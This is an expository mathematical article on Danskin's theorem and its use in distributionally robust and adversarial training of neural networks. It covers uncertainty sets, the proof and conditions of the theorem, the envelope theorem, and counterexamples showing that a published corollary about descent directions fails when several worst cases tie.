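# Danskin's theorem and the training of distributionally robust models

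## Worst-case training as two nested problems

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) is a method for training a model, or making another decision from data, when the probability distribution behind the data is uncertain. Ordinary training seeks the parameters with the lowest average loss on the training data. DRO considers a set of plausible distributions and seeks the parameters with the lowest worst-case average loss across that set. The method comes from operations research. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) traces it to Herbert Scarf's 1958 work on a seller who must order stock while knowing only the mean and variance of demand. Its main uses in machine learning are keeping models from failing on small groups within their data and making classifiers withstand inputs deliberately altered to fool them.

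For neural networks, such training usually alternates between searching for the worst distribution for the current model and taking a gradient step on the model with that distribution held fixed. The gradient is therefore computed without accounting for how the worst distribution changes with the model. Danskin's theorem, a classical result about the derivatives of maxima, gives conditions under which this is still the true gradient of the worst-case loss.

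### From the average to the worst case

Write θ for the model's parameters and ℓ(θ; x, y) for its loss on an input x with label y. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM), the standard procedure, minimises the average loss over the N training examples:

```
minimise over θ:   (1/N) Σᵢ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ)
```

A model can have high average accuracy and still perform poorly on a small group. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built a dataset of bird photographs in which waterbirds mostly appear against water and landbirds against land. Only 56 of its 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. A network they trained by ERM classified 97.3% of the test images correctly overall, but only 60.0% in its worst group.

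The robust objective replaces the average by a maximum over distributions Q:

```
minimise over θ:   φ(θ) = max over Q in U of  E_Q[ ℓ(θ; x, y) ]
```

Here E_Q is the average under Q, and U is the uncertainty set (operations researchers often say "ambiguity set"), which contains every distribution the model should handle. φ(θ) is the worst-case loss. Computing it for a fixed θ is the inner maximisation, and lowering it by changing θ is the outer minimisation. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) uses both terms. Researchers customarily say that an adversary chooses Q, though many applications have no hostile party and the word only names the maximisation. A distribution Q that attains the worst-case loss is a maximiser. If U contains only the training distribution, the robust objective is the same as ERM.

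Changing the objective alone does not change the trained model very much. A network large enough to fit every training example drives both the average loss and the worst-case loss to zero, so the same parameters minimize both objectives. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs that they sorted by hair colour and gender, Sagawa and colleagues found that ERM and robust training both reached 41.1% test accuracy in the worst group. With a strong penalty on large parameters, which kept the networks from fitting the training data perfectly, ERM reached 37.8% and robust training 86.7%.

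### What the adversary may choose

Most uncertainty sets in machine learning let the adversary either reweight the training data or move the data points. The table lists the standard cases, where q is the adversary's weights, p is the share of each group or example in the training set, and z is a moved data point.

| Uncertainty set | Adversary's variable | Constraint or penalty | Inner problem |
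|---|---|---|---|
| All mixtures of groups | weights q | qᵢ ≥ 0, Σ qᵢ = 1 | linear |
| CVaR at level α | weights q | also qᵢ ≤ pᵢ/α | linear |
| Chi-square ball | weights q | also ½ Σ pᵢ(qᵢ/pᵢ − 1)² ≤ ρ | linear objective (hence concave) on a curved convex set |
| KL ball | weights q | also Σ qᵢ log(qᵢ/pᵢ) ≤ ρ | linear objective (hence concave) on a curved convex set |
| Norm ball | one z per example | distance from z to x at most r | neither linear nor concave, for neural networks |
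| Wasserstein ball, penalised form | one z per example | subtract γ·c(z, x) from the loss | strongly concave for a smooth loss and large γ; otherwise usually neither |

The adversary maximises Σ qᵢ Lᵢ(θ) for every reweighting set, where Lᵢ is the loss of group or example i. The sets differ only in the region q may occupy. When every mixture of groups is allowed, that region is a simplex. The sum is linear in q, and a linear function on a simplex has a maximum at a corner, so all the weight goes to one group and φ(θ) is the largest group loss. Sagawa and colleagues call this version group DRO.

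For N examples that start with equal weight, conditional value at risk (CVaR) caps each example's new weight at 1/(αN). The adversary assigns weight in order of decreasing loss, giving each example as much as the cap allows until the weights sum to one. The result is the mean loss over the worst fraction α of the data, which is the ordinary average when α = 1.

The chi-square and Kullback–Leibler (KL) balls instead bound how far q as a whole may be from p. Kuhn and colleagues note that for discrete data, such as a training set, the inner problem is a finite convex program, which standard methods solve. Because the boundary of such a ball is curved, a linear function has only one maximiser on it when the radius ρ is what limits the adversary. *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Levy, Carmon and colleagues, 2020) also studies a penalised form, which drops the radius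 and subtracts a multiple of the chi-square divergence from the weighted loss. This makes the inner objective strictly concave in q, so it again has a single maximiser. Kuhn and colleagues define the chi-square divergence without the factor ½, so a given ball has twice the radius in their notation.

Adversarial training, the main use of the second family, concerns inputs that are absent from the data, which no reweighting can produce. Each image x has a small ball around it, commonly the set of images in which no pixel differs from x by more than r, and the adversary looks for the point z in that ball with the highest loss. The objective is the average of these maximum losses. It fits the general form above because moving each example within its ball amounts to choosing a new distribution.

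Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a one-step search for such a point, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It treats the loss as linear in the input. A linear function on a box is largest at a corner, and the signs of the gradient identify the corner:

```
FGSM:   z = x + r · sign(gradient of ℓ in x)
```

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size s and recomputes the gradient at each. After every step it projects the point back to the nearest point of the ball:

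```
PGD:    z ← project( z + s · sign(gradient of ℓ in z) )
```

(The method is called descent because it descends on the negative of the loss.) For handwritten digits, with pixel values between 0 and 1, Mądry and colleagues used r = 0.3 and 40 steps of size 0.01 from a random starting point in the ball. One network's accuracy fell from 99.2% on unaltered digits to 6.4% under FGSM alone. Neither procedure is guaranteed to find the maximiser, because a network's loss is not a concave function of its input and may have many separate peaks.

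A Wasserstein ball relaxes the per-example limit by restricting only the average movement, so the adversary can leave most examples unchanged and move a few a long way. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the lowest average transport cost of turning one into the other, where moving a unit of probability from x to z has cost c(z, x). The expected loss is linear in the distribution Q, but this is of little direct help because Q now ranges over an infinite-dimensional space. *Efficient Data Fusion in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, a paper from November 2026, still identifies this inner worst-case expectation as the central challenge of its DRO problem.

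Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, make the problem manageable by replacing the budget with a price γ on movement. By a duality result, the maximum over distributions then splits into one ordinary search per training example:

```
max over z of   ℓ(θ; z) − γ · c(z, x)
```

Suppose the gradient of the loss in z changes at a rate of at most K, and the cost c curves upward at least as fast as half the squared distance. Then for γ > K the cost term outweighs any upward curvature of the loss, so the search objective has a single peak and gradient ascent finds it quickly. However, a large γ gives less robustness because it corresponds to a small ball. The argument also needs a smooth loss. Networks built from ReLU units, which output max(0, t), do not meet this condition because of the kink at zero, and Sinha and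 colleagues prove that finding worst-case perturbations for them is NP-hard.

*Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (Konti, Shen and colleagues, 2025) combines the two families. Its adversary can move points within each group and also reweight the groups, for cases where the training data give a poor picture of each group.

### Three languages and two models

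The choice of uncertainty set can reverse the ranking of two models. *Distributionally Robust Multilingual Machine Translation* (Zhou, Levy and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example. One translation model has losses of 0.1, 0.1 and 1.1 on three language pairs, and another has a loss of 1.0 on each. Under the plain maximum, the first model scores 1.1 and the second 1.0, so group DRO selects the second, even though its loss is 0.9 higher on two pairs and only 0.1 lower on the third.

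Now restrict the adversary to a chi-square ball of radius 0.1 around equal training shares. For the first model the worst weights are about 0.23, 0.23 and 0.54, and the worst-case loss is

```
0.23 × 0.1 + 0.23 × 0.1 + 0.54 × 1.1 ≈ 0.64
```

The second model still scores 1.0, since reweighting equal numbers doesn't change their average, and the ranking of the two models is now reversed. As the radius increases, the first model's score rises from its plain average of 0.43 towards 1.1, passing 1.0 at a radius of about 0.72. At a radius of 1, the ball covers every weighting and the objective is the plain maximum again.

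Zhou and colleagues think most practitioners would pick the first model, which seems right for a general translation service. Someone who cares only about the third language would still do better with the second model. Zhou and colleagues' experiments on four real language pairs agree with the example. In translation into English, the plain maximum gave an average BLEU score (a standard measure of overlap with reference translations) of 23.38, and the chi-square ball gave 24.57 with the same type of training algorithm. But ERM with extra sampling of the smaller languages reached 24.76. The chi-square objective overtook it, at 25.06, only after the researchers also changed how often they updated the adversary's weights.

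### The alternating loop

Whatever the set, the basic training procedure is the same. Let L(θ, z) be the loss once the adversary has made its choice z; for the reweighting sets, read q for z and the weighted sum for L. With a step size η, the loop is:

```
repeat:
    take the training data
    z⋆ ← a maximiser of L(θ, z) over the uncertainty set
    g  ← gradient of L(θ, z⋆) in θ, with z⋆ held constant    ◄ needs justifying
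    θ  ← θ − η · g
```

For reweighting, g is the weighted sum of the separate gradients. At the first translation model, it would be 0.23 times the gradient for each of the two easy languages plus 0.54 times the gradient for the hard one. For adversarial training, g is the ordinary training gradient on the perturbed images, which makes the method easy to add to existing code.

The fourth line needs an argument because z⋆ depends on θ. Where that dependence is smooth, the chain rule gives the derivative of the worst-case loss φ(θ) = L(θ, z⋆(θ)) as two terms:

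```
dφ/dθ  =  ∂L/∂θ  +  (∂z⋆/∂θ)ᵀ · ∂L/∂z
```

The loop computes the first term and omits the second, which does not obviously vanish. A maximiser often lies on the boundary of the uncertainty set, where ∂L/∂z is not zero because the loss would rise further if the set were larger. In group DRO the maximiser can also jump from one group to another as θ changes, and ∂z⋆/∂θ does not exist at the jump.

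Mądry and colleagues raise the same doubt about adversarial training, asking whether the gradient at the maximiser gives a direction that reduces the worst-case loss. They answer with Danskin's theorem but concede that their networks violate its assumptions. As empirical support, they report that the loss on adversarial examples fell consistently during training.

The loop can depart from the theory in four ways. First, several choices may tie for the worst-case loss. At the second translation model, for example, every weighting is a maximiser, and different weightings can give different gradients. Second, the adversary's search may be inexact, as is normal with FGSM and PGD, leaving an inner gap ε between the loss at its actual choice and the true worst-case loss. Third, a program may compute the worst weights on a small random batch. Levy and colleagues show that the average of the resulting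 gradients is generally not the gradient of the full worst-case loss. Fourth, the adversary's choice may be stale, meaning that it suited an earlier model. This can happen when Zhou and colleagues recompute the language weights once per pass over the data, from running averages of past losses.

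## Danskin's theorem: statement, proof and conditions

John Danskin published the theorem in 1966 in *The Theory of Max-Min, with Applications*, a paper on military planning and related problems. In one of its examples, one side builds defences in concrete long before a battle, and the other side plans its attack with full knowledge of them. The defender has to optimise a function that includes the attacker's best reply. Such a function can have kinks even if everything that goes into it is smooth, so Danskin needed a kind of derivative that still exists at a kink. Robust training has the same order of moves, with the model's parameters as the defences and the worst distribution as the attack.

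### The statement

Let Z be the uncertainty set, so that φ(θ) is the maximum of L(θ, z) over z in Z. Let ∇L(θ, z) be the gradient of L in θ with z held constant. The theorem assumes that Z is compact and does not change with θ, and that L and ∇L are jointly continuous in θ and z. Danskin (1967), in *The directional derivative*, allows Z to be any compact topological space, but adds that readers may think of it as a closed bounded set in Euclidean space.

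Let Z⋆(θ) be the set of maximisers at θ. Under these assumptions φ has a one-sided derivative in every direction d:

```
φ′(θ; d)  =  limit as t ↓ 0 of  [φ(θ + t·d) − φ(θ)] / t
          =  max over z⋆ in Z⋆(θ) of   d · ∇L(θ, z⋆)
```

The dot in the second line is the inner product. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) and Cevher (2023), in *Mathematics of Data*, give the same formula. The theorem does not require L to be convex in θ, or to be concave or differentiable in z, so it applies to an adversary that picks one group from a finite list as well as to one that perturbs pixels.

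Suppose a model has a single parameter θ, and two groups tie for the highest loss, φ, at some value of θ. As θ increases from that value, one group's loss rises at rate 2 and the other's at rate 0.5, so φ rises at the larger rate, 2. As θ decreases, the two losses change at rates −2 and −0.5. The larger of these is −0.5, so φ falls at rate 0.5. The graph of φ has a kink at this point, where both one-sided derivatives exist but the ordinary derivative does not.

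### The proof

The proof bounds the difference quotient from below and above by the same number. For the lower bound, take any maximiser z⋆ at θ and let the adversary keep it while the model moves a distance t in direction d. At the new parameters z⋆ may no longer be the best choice, so φ(θ + t·d) is at least L(θ + t·d, z⋆). At θ itself, φ(θ) equals L(θ, z⋆). Subtracting and dividing by t gives

```
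[φ(θ + t·d) − φ(θ)] / t   ≥   [L(θ + t·d, z⋆) − L(θ, z⋆)] / t
```

As t shrinks to zero, the right-hand side tends to d · ∇L(θ, z⋆). The inequality holds for every maximiser z⋆, so every limiting value of the left-hand side is at least the largest value of d · ∇L(θ, z⋆) among the maximisers. Yu (2012) points out in *The Differentiability of the Upper Envelop* that this half of the proof does not use compactness.

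For the upper bound, take step lengths t₁, t₂, … that shrink to zero and along which the quotient approaches its largest limiting value. Let zₙ be a maximiser at θ + tₙ·d. One exists because a continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. The adversary could also have chosen zₙ at θ, so φ(θ) is at least L(θ, zₙ), and

```
[φ(θ + tₙ·d) − φ(θ)] / tₙ   ≤   [L(θ + tₙ·d, zₙ) − L(θ, zₙ)] / tₙ
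                             =   d · ∇L(θ + sₙ·d, zₙ)
```

for some sₙ between 0 and tₙ, by the mean value theorem. Since Z is compact, a subsequence of the zₙ converges to some point z̄ in Z. (In a general topological space the argument uses nets instead of sequences.)

We still have to show that z̄ is a maximiser at θ. By the choice of zₙ, L(θ + tₙ·d, zₙ) ≥ L(θ + tₙ·d, z) for every z in Z. Since L is continuous, letting n → ∞ gives L(θ, z̄) ≥ L(θ, z) for every z in Z, so z̄ belongs to Z⋆(θ). Because ∇L is also continuous, the upper bound tends to d · ∇L(θ, z̄), which is at most the maximum of d · ∇L(θ, z) over z in Z⋆(θ). The two bounds agree, so the limit exists and has the stated value.

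Compactness ensures that, as models approach θ, a subsequence of their worst cases converges to a worst case for θ. The classical argument proves that this subsequence exists but gives no way to compute it. *Towards a constructive framework for control theory* (2025) proves a version of the theorem that avoids the subsequence by working with sets of approximate optimisers.

### A single maximiser

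If Z⋆(θ) contains only one point z⋆, the maximum in the formula has only one term, and φ′(θ; d) = d · ∇L(θ, z⋆) for every d. This expression is linear in d, so opposite directions have opposite slopes and there is no kink. The assumptions also make φ Lipschitz near θ, meaning that its value changes by at most a constant times the distance moved. For a Lipschitz function of finitely many parameters, one-sided derivatives that are linear in d are enough for full differentiability. Therefore

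```
∇φ(θ) = ∇L(θ, z⋆)
```

Danskin's theorem justifies the fourth line of the training loop. For the first translation model under the chi-square ball, the worst weights are unique, so the weighted sum of the three languages' gradients is exactly the gradient of the worst-case loss.

The theorem does not require a unique maximiser. *Barycentric Weak Inner-Product Gromov-Wasserstein* (2026) states it with a weaker condition, under which φ is differentiable whenever all maximisers (or minimisers, for a minimum) give the same gradient. The paper applies this version to a transport problem in which several plans may be optimal but all give the same gradient. If the gradients differ, a step against only one of them may fail to reduce φ, contrary to a corollary that Mądry and colleagues drew from the theorem.

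### Why the adversary's movement drops out

A one-dimensional example can be worked by hand. Let L(θ, z) = θz − z²/2. For fixed θ the derivative in z is θ − z, so the maximiser is z⋆ = θ. Substituting it gives

```
φ(θ)  = θ·θ − θ²/2 = θ²/2
φ′(θ) = θ
∂L/∂θ = z,  which equals θ at z⋆
```

Differentiating L with respect to θ while holding z fixed at z⋆ gives the correct gradient of the maximised loss, even though z⋆ changes at the same rate as θ here. The chain rule term this omits is (dz⋆/dθ)(∂L/∂z) = 1 × 0 = 0. This term is zero at any interior optimum where z⋆ depends smoothly on θ, because ∂L/∂z is zero there.

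At θ = 2, for example, the adversary chooses z = 2, and holding z there gives the line 2θ − 2, which touches φ(θ) = θ²/2 at θ = 2. At θ = 2.1 the line is at 2.2 and φ is at 2.205, so changing z gains the adversary 0.005, half the square of the step in θ. Because the gain is proportional to the square of the step, it affects the curvature of φ but not its slope at θ = 2. The second derivative of φ is 1, while that of L in θ with z held constant is 0. Danskin's theorem covers only the first derivative, so a method that also uses curvature has to account for the adversary's response.

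On the boundary of the uncertainty set ∂L/∂z need not be zero, and a different argument is needed. Describe the set by b(z) ≤ 0, and suppose that the boundary is smooth and that z⋆ stays on it as θ changes slightly. At a maximiser on the boundary, the loss must not increase in any direction along the boundary, so ∂L/∂z is perpendicular to it. The movement of z⋆ is along the boundary. The product of the two is therefore zero:

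```
∂L/∂z = λ · ∂b/∂z                 (λ is a Lagrange multiplier)
(∂z⋆/∂θ)ᵀ · ∂b/∂z = 0             (because b(z⋆(θ)) stays at 0)
hence  (∂z⋆/∂θ)ᵀ · ∂L/∂z = 0
```

When one group in group DRO has a strictly higher loss than every other group, z⋆ is at a corner of the simplex, with all the weight on that group. A small change in θ leaves z⋆ unchanged, so ∂z⋆/∂θ is zero.

The first translation model, with its chi-square ball of radius 0.1, is a numerical example of the boundary case. If its loss on the first language rises from 0.1 to 0.2, the adversary's weight on that language rises from 0.228 to 0.245. The table compares the true change in φ with the change predicted using the old weights.

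| Rise in the first loss | Predicted change, old weights | True change in φ | Part due to the new weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.02279 | 0.02362 | 0.00083 |
| 0.01 | 0.002279 | 0.002287 | 0.000008 |

Making the step ten times smaller makes the contribution of the new weights about a hundred times smaller.

Danskin's theorem also covers points where the chain rule does not apply because the maximiser is not differentiable. If z in the quadratic example is restricted to [−1, 1], the maximiser is θ for −1 ≤ θ ≤ 1 and 1 for θ > 1, so its derivative jumps from 1 to 0 at θ = 1. But φ is still differentiable there. It equals θ²/2 just below θ = 1 and θ − 1/2 above it, and both expressions have slope 1 at θ = 1. The gradient in θ at the maximiser is also 1.

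The theorem requires Z to stay the same as θ changes. If the constraint that defines Z depends on θ, changing θ relaxes or tightens it, and the derivative gains a term for this effect. Yu gives a version for concave problems that replaces the derivative of L with the derivative of the Lagrangian, which includes the constraint weighted by its multiplier.

### Convex and weakly convex losses

Dimitri Bertsekas extended the result in 1971 for losses that are convex in θ, such as the logistic loss of a linear classifier. A subgradient of a convex function at θ is a vector g for which the function never drops below its tangent plane with slope g:

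```
φ(θ′)  ≥  φ(θ) + g · (θ′ − θ)     for every θ′
```

The subdifferential ∂φ(θ) is the set of all such vectors. Cevher's version of the theorem assumes that Z is compact, L is continuous and L(·, z) is convex for every z. Then φ is convex, and its subdifferential is the convex hull (the set of all weighted averages) of the subgradients of L at all the maximisers. If L is smooth, these subgradients are the gradients, but L may also have kinks in θ, as the hinge loss does.

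Half of this result has a one-line proof. If z⋆ is a maximiser at θ and g is a subgradient of L(·, z⋆) at θ, then φ(θ′) ≥ L(θ′, z⋆) ≥ L(θ, z⋆) + g · (θ′ − θ), and L(θ, z⋆) equals φ(θ). So the gradient at any maximiser is a subgradient of φ, even when several maximisers tie. For smooth losses, the other half follows from Danskin's formula, which gives the largest value of d · g over the hull for every d, because these values determine a closed convex set.

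Losses of neural networks are not convex in their parameters, but a weaker property is often enough. Suppose that ∇L changes with θ at a rate of at most H, for every z. Adding (H/2)‖θ‖² to L then makes it convex in θ, since the added curvature outweighs any downward curvature of the loss. The maximum of convex functions is convex, so φ(θ) + (H/2)‖θ‖² is convex too, and φ is said to be H-weakly convex. The added term does not involve z and leaves the maximisers unchanged. One can therefore apply the convex version and subtract the gradient of the added term, Hθ. *Nonconvex-Nonconcave Min-Max Optimization with a Small Maximization Domain* (2021) proves in this way that ∂φ(θ) is again the closed convex hull of the gradients at the maximisers. The tangent inequality becomes

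```
φ(θ′)  ≥  φ(θ) + g · (θ′ − θ) − (H/2)‖θ′ − θ‖²
```

A weakly convex function can have kinks that open upwards, like that of |θ|, but not peaks like that of −|θ|. If a minimum lies at an upward kink, the gradient may not become small as training approaches it, so the gradient's size is a poor test of convergence. *Alternating proximal-gradient steps for (stochastic) nonconvex-concave minimax problems* (2020) instead measures progress by the gradient of the Moreau envelope, a smoothed version of φ whose value at θ is the minimum over u of φ(u) plus a multiple of ‖u − θ‖². If this gradient is small, θ is near a point at which φ has a small subgradient.

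Both versions of the theorem allow infinitely many maximisers, but some convergence proofs assume a finite number. Li, Kuhn and Sutter (2023), in *Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets*, criticise an earlier proof for making this assumption, which they note is difficult to check in practice. That proof concerned decision problems in which the adversary chooses how actions change the state of the environment.

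### The envelope theorem of Milgrom and Segal

Economists call this formula the envelope theorem, because the graph of φ is the upper envelope of the graphs of L(·, z). *Envelope Theorems for Arbitrary Choice Sets* (Milgrom and Segal, 2002) showed that it holds wherever φ is differentiable, with no conditions on the choice set Z, which need not be compact or convex, or have any notion of distance.

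For the proof, let z⋆ be a maximiser at θ₀, and suppose that φ and L(·, z⋆) are both differentiable there. The difference φ(θ) − L(θ, z⋆) is never negative and is zero at θ₀, so it has a minimum there. Its gradient at θ₀ is therefore zero, which gives ∇φ(θ₀) = ∇_θ L(θ₀, z⋆).

Danskin's conditions guarantee that φ is differentiable when the maximiser is unique. Milgrom and Segal's formula instead assumes differentiability, which Yu remarks is usually hard to verify. Under Danskin's conditions, however, φ is locally Lipschitz and therefore differentiable except on a set of zero volume. Milgrom and Segal's formula then shows that, at almost every θ, the gradient at any maximiser is the gradient of φ. But minimising a maximum tends to lead to the exceptional points. In group DRO, for instance, training may lower the worst group's loss until it equals another group's.

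There is also an integral form, which Yu credits to Milgrom and Segal. Under suitable integrability conditions, and if maximisers exist along almost all of the path, the change in φ between two models is

```
φ(θ + d) − φ(θ)  =  ∫ from 0 to 1 of  d · ∇L(θ + s·d, z⋆(s)) ds
```

where z⋆(s) is any maximiser at θ + s·d. The choice among tied maximisers does not matter, and z⋆(s) may jump as s increases.

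Sinander (2022) proved in *The Converse Envelope Theorem* that the envelope formula is equivalent to a first-order condition on the choices, again without any structure on the choice set. A choice that is stationary but not optimal can also satisfy a first-order condition, so even a perfect match with the envelope formula would not prove that an adversary had found the worst case.

### The conditions and real networks

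Few neural networks satisfy Danskin's conditions exactly. Cevher notes that ReLU units and max-pooling, which keeps the largest of several values, stop the loss from being continuously differentiable. The usual defence is that training rarely lands on a kink, where the gradient jumps. This defence can fail when an adversary moves data points, because the worst case may lie on a kink for every value of θ.

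*Conservative parametric optimality and the ridge method for tame min-max problems* (Pauwels, 2021) gives a small example, L(θ, z) = −|θ − z|. The maximiser is z⋆ = θ and φ is zero everywhere, so the correct gradient is always zero. But L has a kink at the maximiser, where its slope in θ changes from 1 to −1, and the envelope formula allows every value from −1 to 1. Software that assigned the slope 1 to this kink would keep changing θ although φ is flat. This cannot happen with reweighting, because the adversary does not move the data and the weighted loss is linear in q. Kinks in θ then cause the same problems as in ERM.

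To fix this, Pauwels differentiates in θ and z together and keeps only the generalised gradients whose z part is zero. In the example, the joint gradients at the kink are (s, −s) with s between −1 and 1, so only s = 0 qualifies, which gives the correct answer. Pauwels proves that this procedure works for "definable" functions, a class that includes everything built from finitely many polynomial pieces and covers most losses in use. The result equals the true gradient except on a finite union of lower-dimensional surfaces. If the parameters stay bounded and the step sizes shrink slowly enough, the worst-case loss converges, and the limit points satisfy a first-order optimality condition. Definability matters because Pauwels also constructs a Lipschitz function outside the class for which the method can get stuck at any point, even though no point is critical in any reasonable sense.

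These guarantees assume a global maximiser at each step and give no rate of convergence. The ordinary training loop also differentiates only in θ and does not check the z part. I therefore read Pauwels's theorem as good evidence that kinks are manageable in principle, but only indirect support for the code people run.

An adversary that is itself a network raises a different problem, because its choice z is a vector of weights and the set of all weight vectors is unbounded. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), for example, a generator produces images or other data, and the adversary is a second network that learns to tell the generator's output from real data. Munk, Harvey and Wood (2020), in *Assisting the Adversary to Improve GAN Training*, extend Milgrom and Segal's argument to GANs in general. If the relevant functions are differentiable and the adversary is optimal, the generator's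 usual gradient is exact. But they add that the adversary is essentially never optimal in practice, partly because it receives only a few updates between generator steps.

Munk and colleagues add a penalty to the generator's loss, proportional to the squared norm of the adversary's own gradient, to steer the generator towards points where the current adversary is optimal. Clipping the adversary's weights to a fixed interval, as some GANs do, would make the choice set compact, as Danskin's theorem requires. But the optimum could then lie on the boundary, where the adversary's gradient need not be zero, so the reason for penalizing it would no longer hold. Munk and colleagues do not claim that their method works in that case.

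Unbounded sets can make the theorem fail outright. Let z range over all numbers from zero upwards, and let

```
L(θ, z) = θ · z/(1 + z)  −  z/(1 + z²)
```

At θ = 0 the only maximiser is z = 0, and the gradient there is 0. For θ > 0, the adversary can bring the loss arbitrarily close to θ by making z very large, but no z attains this supremum. The worst-case loss φ(θ) is therefore 0 to the left of zero and θ to the right, so its slope to the right of zero is 1, which differs from the gradient at the unique maximiser. Yu's version without compactness handles this example by replacing maximisers with maximising sequences, whose losses approach φ(θ). Along z = 1, 2, 3, … the loss at θ = 0 tends to zero and the slope tends to 1, which is the correct derivative. This version requires the difference quotients to converge uniformly over all z.

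In other cases the worst-case loss is infinite. Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro (2026), in *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training*, study squared loss with a Wasserstein ball of order p. A ball of radius r lets the adversary move a fraction r^p/D^p of the data a distance D. The squared loss of the moved points grows like D², so the average loss grows like r^p · D^(2−p). If p < 2, this grows without limit as D increases, so φ is infinite and cannot be differentiated unless the model ignores its inputs.

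For p of at least 2, Stefansson and colleagues rewrite the problem so that the adversary chooses one movement budget per example, with the budgets ranging over a compact set. This removes the difficulty with unboundedness, though kinks remain where an example's prediction error is zero. A penalty can also remove the difficulty with unboundedness. In the quadratic example, z can be any real number, but the term −z²/2 keeps the maximiser at θ, so restricting z to a large enough interval does not change the value function near a given θ. The same reasoning applies to the penalised Wasserstein problem of Sinha and colleagues when γ is large enough to make it strongly concave. *Directional subdifferential of the value function* (2022) states a related relaxation precisely for minimisation problems, replacing compactness of the whole set with a weaker condition along one direction of movement.

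### Freezing an adversary in reinforcement learning

*Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* (Freed, Singh and colleagues, 2026) uses the theorem to simplify the training of an agent that should ignore irrelevant detail, such as a video playing behind a robot. An encoder compresses the agent's past observations and actions into a short latent state. A dynamics model predicts the next latent state from the current one and the agent's action. An adversary network predicts the same state from the full history. If the adversary predicts better than the dynamics model, the encoder has probably discarded something useful.

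Let ω stand for the parameters of the encoder and the models, and ψ for those of the adversary. The agent's training objective is

```
maximise over ω:   A(ω) − max over ψ of F(ω, ψ)
```

where F is the adversary's expected log-likelihood and A collects the log-likelihoods of the dynamics and reward models. The best ψ depends on ω, so an exact derivative might seem to require differentiating through the adversary's training. Freed and colleagues show by Milgrom and Segal's argument that it does not, and they cite Danskin's theorem for conditions under which the maximum is differentiable.

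A network never has a unique best weight vector, since swapping two hidden units changes the weights but not the function. The theorem only requires that all the maximisers give the same gradient, and they do if the adversary network can represent the true distribution. Only the true distribution maximises expected log-likelihood, so every maximiser then predicts the same probabilities, and F depends on ψ only through those probabilities.

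Only the adversary's weights are frozen. The encoder still receives gradients through the latent states, which are both the adversary's inputs and its prediction targets. The theorem requires the full gradient at the maximiser, and cutting these connections would remove part of it.

In practice, the adversary takes one step for each step of the model, with a learning rate of 0.0003 compared with 0.0001 for the encoder, so that it stays close to its optimum. On six control tasks with visual distractors, the full method had a mean return of 701, compared with 606 without the adversarial term. This is evidence that the term is useful, but it does not test the gradient's accuracy. The implementation also departs from the theorem by clipping parts of the objective at zero whenever the adversary predicts worse than the dynamics model. Freed and colleagues acknowledge that their gradient result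 does not cover the clipped objective, because the adversary is then no longer optimising the same quantity that appears in the model's loss.

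## When several worst cases tie

With a single maximiser, the training loop follows the true gradient of the worst-case loss. When several maximisers tie, the loop still uses only one of them, and most users of adversarial training assumed that any one would work. They relied on Corollary A.2 in the appendix of Mądry and colleagues' paper, which states that the negative gradient at any maximiser is a descent direction for φ if that gradient is nonzero. The corollary is false when maximisers tie, though training that relies on it often works.

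### The error in Corollary A.2

The proof applies Danskin's formula in the direction of the gradient itself. Let z̄ be the chosen maximiser and g = ∇L(θ, z̄). Since z̄ is one of the points over which the formula takes its maximum,

```
φ′(θ; g)  =  max over z⋆ in Z⋆(θ) of  g · ∇L(θ, z⋆)   ≥   g · g  =  ‖g‖²  >  0
```

This line is correct, and it means that φ rises when the model moves along g. Mądry and colleagues conclude that φ falls along −g. That would follow for a differentiable function, whose slopes in opposite directions are negatives of each other. But φ′ is a one-sided derivative, and at a kink φ can rise both ways. The slope along −g needs its own calculation:

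```
φ′(θ; −g)  =  max over z⋆ of  −g · ∇L(θ, z⋆)   =   − min over z⋆ of  g · ∇L(θ, z⋆)
```

This slope is negative only if g has a positive inner product with the gradient at every maximiser, but the proof shows this only for z̄. For two tied groups with gradients g₁ and g₂, the condition is g₁ · g₂ > 0, so a gradient step on group 1 must also reduce the loss on group 2.

The slip is easy to miss. *Self-Bounding Majority Vote Learning Algorithms* (2021) restates the corollary with the same sign error, giving a positive slope along d as the meaning of descent along −d. (Its own problem does not meet the theorem's assumptions, as the paper itself points out.)

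If the inner problem is a minimisation, one optimiser with a nonzero gradient g is enough to give a descent direction. *A Tale of Evil Twins* (2019) studies an attacker who can alter both an input and the model's parameters to lower a single loss. Danskin's formula then contains a minimum, so the slope along −g is the smallest of the values −g · ∇L over the tied optimisers, which is at most −‖g‖². A step that lowers any one of the tied functions lowers their minimum, but it would have to lower all of them to lower a maximum.

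### Two counterexamples

Cevher's (2023) lecture *Adversarial machine learning and generative adversarial networks*, from the *Mathematics of Data* course, gives a simple counterexample. Let L(θ, z) = θz with z between −1 and 1, so the worst-case loss is φ(θ) = |θ|. At θ = 0 every z gives the same loss, so every z is a worst case. The gradient in θ at z = 1 is 1, but moving θ in the negative gradient direction, −1, raises φ.

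A defender of the corollary could reply that θ = 0 is already the minimum, where no direction lowers φ, and that the corollary only needs an exception for minima. An example with two parameters rules this out:

```
φ(θ)  =  max( θ₁ + 2θ₂ ,  θ₁ − 2θ₂ )  =  θ₁ + 2|θ₂|
```

The two expressions can be read as the losses of two groups, measured from their common value at the origin. Their gradients there are (1, 2) and (1, −2). A gradient step on the first group's loss, with learning rate 0.1, moves the model to (−0.1, −0.2). That group's loss falls to −0.5, but the second group's rises to 0.3, so φ rises from 0 to 0.3. A smaller learning rate does not help, because any positive learning rate t raises φ by 3t. The origin is not a minimum, however, since a step of 0.1 along −(1, 0) lowers both losses, and therefore φ, to −0.1.

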